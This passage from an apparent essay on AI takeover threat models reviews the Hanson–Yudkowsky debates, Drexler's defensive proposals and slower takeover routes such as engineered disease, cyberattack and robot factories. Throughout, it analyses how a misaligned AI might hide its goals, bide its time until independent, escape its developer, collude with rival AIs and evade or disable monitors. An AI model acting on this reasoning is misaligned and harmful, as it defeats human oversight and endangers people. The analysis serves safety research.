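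He had made a related argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), an essay about self-sufficiency that listed "genie nanotech" among several futures in which some part of the economy hardly depends on the rest. A factory of Drexler's kind would need to control atoms and also automate quality control, waste handling and error recovery within one device. People are rich because they divide work across the world. Hanson wrote that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but connected groups are too, and they remain far ahead.

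Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because each improvement in his tools led to too little further improvement. Engelbart's team also bought its chips and electricity from others, so it couldn't use its own advances to improve them. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improved its own thinking would gain much more from each round of improvement. On self-sufficiency, Hanson argued that factories could become highly automated and still specialise, with each group shipping parts to the others. Yudkowsky replied that most computers do their own work on general-purpose processors, even though sending data to a distant specialised machine is very cheap. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing are old enough to be fairly well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody really knows which way future conditions will push them.

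Hanson's argument works well for ordinary companies, which have no reason to give up the benefits of trade. An AI that planned to do without people would have such a reason, and might accept a great deal of inefficiency. It also wouldn't have to start out more productive than the world economy if it could grow much faster. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to answer. Millions of copies of an AI in a data centre could replace the large community of tool builders if they could supply those insights. But many insights about a physical machine come from using it, so the copies would have to wait until the machine existed.

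Hanson and Yudkowsky both appealed to history. Hanson accepted that the form of life we know seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, a completely decisive win for a first mover. Farming and industry spread their benefits more widely, which he thought was mainly because people could copy one another's methods. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) describes a rematch on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a much larger share of their new world than early farmers and industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. An AI could make its methods hard to copy by keeping them secret, but they would be easy to copy if somebody stole the model.

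### Factories that make most of themselves

Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt the assumption behind a sudden lead, that somebody will abruptly have a replicator while nobody else has anything like it. Self-replication comes in degrees, and a factory might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts while still needing an expensive chip from outside.

Suppose each new factory makes a share *f* of the next one, and outside suppliers deliver a fixed amount of the remaining parts each month. The number of new factories per month is then proportional to

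1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

If a factory makes half of its own parts, the same suppliers can support twice as many new factories. At 90 per cent they can support ten times as many, and at 99 per cent a hundred times as many. But suppliers still limit growth until factories make all their own parts. Rivals would therefore see factories keep getting cheaper for some time before anybody had a true replicator. By the time one country had machines that could run on natural materials, others might have machines that ran on purified ones, and all of them would still have their old weapons, including nuclear missiles.

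The same gradual process would probably spread the technology across the economy. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, expected atomically precise manufacturing to develop in many industries at once, as computers did. They judged that it would probably help with nuclear disarmament but would worsen violence by rogue groups and the dangers of AI. They did not quantify these effects. Spreading the technology would reduce any one owner's advantage, but it would also give more people and more AIs the means to cause harm.

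Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology might arrive smoothly, mainly because design would stay difficult even after manufacturing became easy. He still expected such a world to be unstable. Today, when a laboratory announces a battery that is 50 per cent better, it can take years to have any effect because somebody has to build a factory first. If rivals could rebuild all their weapons within minutes, the same announcement could set off a military crisis.

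He sorted technologies into three groups: those where nobody wins everything even if no one shares, those where one side pulls ahead unless the leaders share their progress, and those where somebody eventually gets the option of taking over even if everyone has been sharing. He put nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third. So by his account, nanotechnology in human hands probably wouldn't have to produce a single winner. Much of the decisive advantage in his argument comes from the AI, which might carry out the intermediate stages quickly and in private. Whether it could depends mostly on how many physical experiments it needs and whether anyone sees them.

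Hanson also objected that people can turn any big technology into a war by expecting one. If each side believes that its rival wants total victory, neither will share or trade. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a decisive lead might get 10 units of whatever it values by trading, and 1,000 by taking everything. If a failed attempt were worth nothing to it, the AI would do better on average by trying to take everything than by trading whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent, so deterrence would do little unless failure were almost certain. An AI that got most of what it wanted from the first 10 units would be far more cautious, so the comparison depends heavily on the AI's goals.

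### Defences and rival AIs

Drexler proposed "active shields" against replicators in 1986. He returned to defence in a report on AI, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), where he argued that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent AIs that don't share its values.

Drexler began by distinguishing AI "superpowers" from "supercapabilities". Bostrom had defined superpowers, in fields such as hacking, strategy and technology development, as abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so only one AI can hold a given superpower at a time. Supercapabilities are abilities that are enormous by present standards. A superintelligence is guaranteed to have supercapabilities, but it has a superpower only if everybody else is far behind. An AI able to design nanoweapons would be much less frightening if other AIs had designed defences against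 them years earlier.

Drexler's preparations would go roughly as follows:

1. Teams of AIs compete in simulation, some inventing attacks and others inventing defences. The simulations give the attackers the benefit of the doubt about what is physically possible, and give the defenders far more resources.
2. Governments deploy the defences that win, before anybody needs them.
3. Surveillance of physical activity sets an upper limit on what any untrusted group could have built.
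4. Security forces, largely automated, step in before a threat gets too big.

Drexler thought this would not require a full solution to the alignment problem, because people could use AI for the separate tasks of design, monitoring and enforcement without putting one all-powerful AI in charge. He also expected the world's total AI capacity to exceed that of any single system. Developers can run many copies and varieties of any AI they build, so they could have some monitor others.

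Preparation matters more against replicators than against most weapons. If a replicator doubles every day, defenders have to destroy half of its machines every day to keep the number steady. Defenders who had no machines in place and began building equally fast replicators ten days late would be outnumbered about a thousand to one. Defences already in place would avoid this race, but they would have to be everywhere, and a worldwide network of powerful defensive machines would be an attractive target for a misaligned AI to take over.

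Several replies to Drexler accompany *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review of his report. One is that AI may develop unevenly. If the United States made a secret advance in chips, it could run AIs that its rivals couldn't, even if the software leaked. Another is that equal rivals might still have a strong incentive to move first. If every government's AI advised that whoever acted first was certain to win, mutual deterrence would fail. A defender might also have to take over the world temporarily so that its own nanobots could clear out the attacker's.

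Rival AIs would protect people only if some of them were on people's side. Yudkowsky suggested in his debate with Hanson that several unfriendly AIs might trade with one another, reach a compromise and consume the biosphere together. Drexler thought developers could make collusion difficult by giving AIs different information and roles and having them compete to find flaws in one another's work. This seems workable for AIs that answer questions within a company, but it is harder to arrange among AIs that belong to hostile governments or have escaped from their owners.

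The largest gap in Drexler's defensive case is that it requires the world to have very capable AI, trust it with security, and build the defences before a dangerous AI acts. A government that did not yet trust its own AIs might hesitate to let them fill the air and oceans with defensive machines. There would be no time for any of this if strong nanotechnology came within weeks of the first superintelligence, though there might be if it took ten years.

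### Does the AI have to be one agent?

Drexler also questioned whether the kind of attacker Yudkowsky describes would exist. He argued that people imagined superintelligence as a single agent with lasting goals because they modeled it on human minds, whereas real AI is a product of research and development and performs tasks. A translation system could know everything about history, chemistry and human motives and still only translate text. Drexler expected this pattern to continue until AI services could perform nearly any task at a superhuman level, including developing new services.

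*Drexler on AI Risk* compares this with Drexler's earlier move from self-copying assemblers to nanofactories. In both cases he kept the rapid growth but removed the single machine that could do everything by itself. The AI services could together make better services without any single AI improving itself.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the idea, because a safer design doesn't prevent someone from building the dangerous version. Drexler accepted that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that some services would themselves be agents with limited goals. In a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) said he worried more about what people would do with advanced AI than about the AI's own plans. A government could use obedient services to design nanoweapons, which raises again the fears he had in 1986.

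The reviewer was about 50 per cent confident that Drexler's approach, combined with ordinary vigilance, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. The reviewer thought one of its weakest parts was the assumption that fairly responsible organisations would develop advanced AI well before anyone else.

Drexler has moved closer to his critics' view. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, he wrote that large language models fit the services picture well, since one general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. But he also took them as evidence that general agents were easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no good reason to build powerful single agents, but he thought people would probably build them anyway. Companies have since put much effort into agents that carry out long tasks alone, so his argument is now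 more useful as design advice than as a prediction.

### Taking over without strong nanotechnology

Suppose that strong nanotechnology is impossible, or takes decades. An AI could still try other routes, and might combine several.

| Route | Speed | Visibility | Could it keep the AI running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nanotechnology, for comparison | Days to months after the first outdoor replicator | Possibly very low until the attack | Yes, if it can build power plants and computers |
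| Engineered biology | Weeks to years | Preparation might stay hidden, but illness would not | Not by itself |
| Robot factories | Years, perhaps less after a large head start | Very high, since they need mines, power and transport | Yes, once they can make chips and repair themselves |
| Cyberattack | Minutes to months | Break-ins can stay hidden, but major damage is obvious | Not for long, because people maintain the machines it seizes |
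| Gradual economic dependence | Years to decades | Open, but it looks like ordinary business | Yes, with people doing the work until robots can |

The times are rough estimates, and a more capable AI might shorten most of them. The two fastest alternatives, engineered biology and cyberattack, do only the first of nanotechnology's two jobs. The two alternatives that could sustain an AI are slow, and people would have to help with them or at least tolerate them.

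A cyberattack would probably come early in any plan, because stolen money and computing power would help with everything else. But hacking has limits. Drexler notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security. Such proofs rule out many attacks, though they assume the hardware behaves as specified and can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

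*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that other technologies could substitute for strong nanotechnology. If diamondoid machines fail, an AI could try organisms that grow machinery, and if those fail, it could use robot factories that build more robot factories, which would require no new physics. The piece suggests that an AI could have the first few factories built in secret or in ordinary factories, so that growth would be well under way before people noticed. One commenter accepted that robot factories would work but thought they would be hard to hide, because nearly everybody would understand the significance of robotic security guards outside a robotic factory.

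Robot factories might grow faster than their size suggests. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes work by Damon Binder, who found that a deliberately simple solar power system, built by an economy with plenty of robot labour, could double within weeks. Chips might therefore be a more likely bottleneck than energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares built the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from routes like these. An AI called Sable gets a copy of itself out of its company's control, acquires money and computing power, and persuades or pays people to work for it. It also interferes with projects that might produce a rival. It then uses an engineered disease that leaves enough people alive to keep industry going. The survivors depend on AI to develop treatments, so they give it more computing power, and robots gradually take over the work of those who died.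 The AI becomes capable enough to do without humanity only later.

This plot deals with the infrastructure problem by having Sable weaken its opponents first and replace them afterwards. That takes much longer than a strike that kills everyone at once, and Sable has to hide its part in the disaster throughout. A suspicious government, or another AI that did not want Sable to win, would have years of evidence to examine.

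In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity even without superhuman intelligence. His argument starts from the claim that training an AI takes vastly more computing power than running it. By the estimates he used, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies worked together against humanity, they would be like a hostile country with a huge and highly skilled population. They could earn money, break into computers, recruit human allies and develop weapons, and they would be very hard to dislodge once they had servers and equipment somewhere people couldn't reach.

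The argument is more convincing about the number of AI workers than about what they could physically control. Hundreds of millions of AI copies in data centres can do an enormous amount of thinking, but at first people own the buildings and the power supply. The copies would need to cooperate for a long time without any of them being exposed. They would have many more chances if companies had already put them in charge of computer security, factories and weapons.

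Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly puts less weight than some earlier work on an extremely rapid jump in ability or on one actor dominating the world. Many separate AIs could each gain a little power in ways their owners never intended, until humanity as a whole had lost control, and this could happen without any single moment that looked like an attack.

A misaligned AI could therefore be dangerous without nanotechnology, but the argument that it could attack without warning depends heavily on nanotechnology. None of the alternatives combines speed, secrecy and self-sufficiency as Yudkowsky's airborne machines would.

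### What slower routes change

A slower takeover gives people more to notice. An AI that needs factories has to acquire land, machines, minerals and electricity, and inspectors can measure all of these. They could also track how much of an automated economy could run without people. The last few parts matter most in partial self-replication, so an AI that could build robots and solar panels but not chips would still depend on whoever made the chips.

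Slower routes also allow people to correct some mistakes. If an AI could win with one hidden project, developers would have to get its goals right the first time. The commenter who expected robot factories to be obvious thought that a weakly superhuman AI with no better tools might leave humanity "two or three shots at alignment". Using those extra chances would still require rival companies and governments to cooperate, possibly while the AI was advising their leaders.

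A dependent AI has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are. Suppose it would have a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacked now, and a 95 per cent chance in two years, once robots could run the economy. If *r* is the chance that people discover its goals or replace it in the meantime, it does better to wait as long as

(1 − *r*) × 95% is greater than 60%

which is true whenever *r* is below about 37 per cent. For those two years it would cooperate, and people would get useful work from it, including work on safety.

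But its good behaviour would be weak evidence about its goals. The same commenter expected that if an AI's easiest path to independence depended on robot factories, alignment would seem to succeed on the first try. The AI would be friendly to everyone and would explain to investors and governments how much they could gain from automation. People would discover its real goals only once the factories could run without human help.

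Better monitoring and frequent replacement of AI models raise *r* in the inequality, which makes a hidden plan less likely to survive but gives a misaligned AI more reason to attack early. An early attack would be more likely to fail, and a failure that did limited damage could alert the world. But an attack using engineered biology could kill a great many people even if it failed to give the AI control.

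Monitoring is most useful when an AI has to take many risky steps, because each one is another chance to catch it. A superintelligence would look for steps that monitors rarely catch, or for ways to disable the monitors. Strong nanotechnology would make monitoring much less useful if it reduced the number of steps that people could see. An AI with a small replicating workshop would no longer need to order parts, hire staff or account for its electricity use.

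A second commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggested that the first superintelligences might not be clever enough to design nanotechnology on the computers available to them, and might spend years building better hardware first. They might also fear creating a more powerful AI that didn't share their goals, and so press people to slow down. That would give people more time, but only if the AIs were more careful than the companies that made them.

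Very few people have tried to estimate how long any of these routes would take. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating the time and resources they would need. For nanotechnology, such a study could start with AIs that match the best human experts, since a smarter group should be at least as fast. If even these AIs could develop it within a few years, developers would have much less reason to count on a misaligned AI needing them for long.
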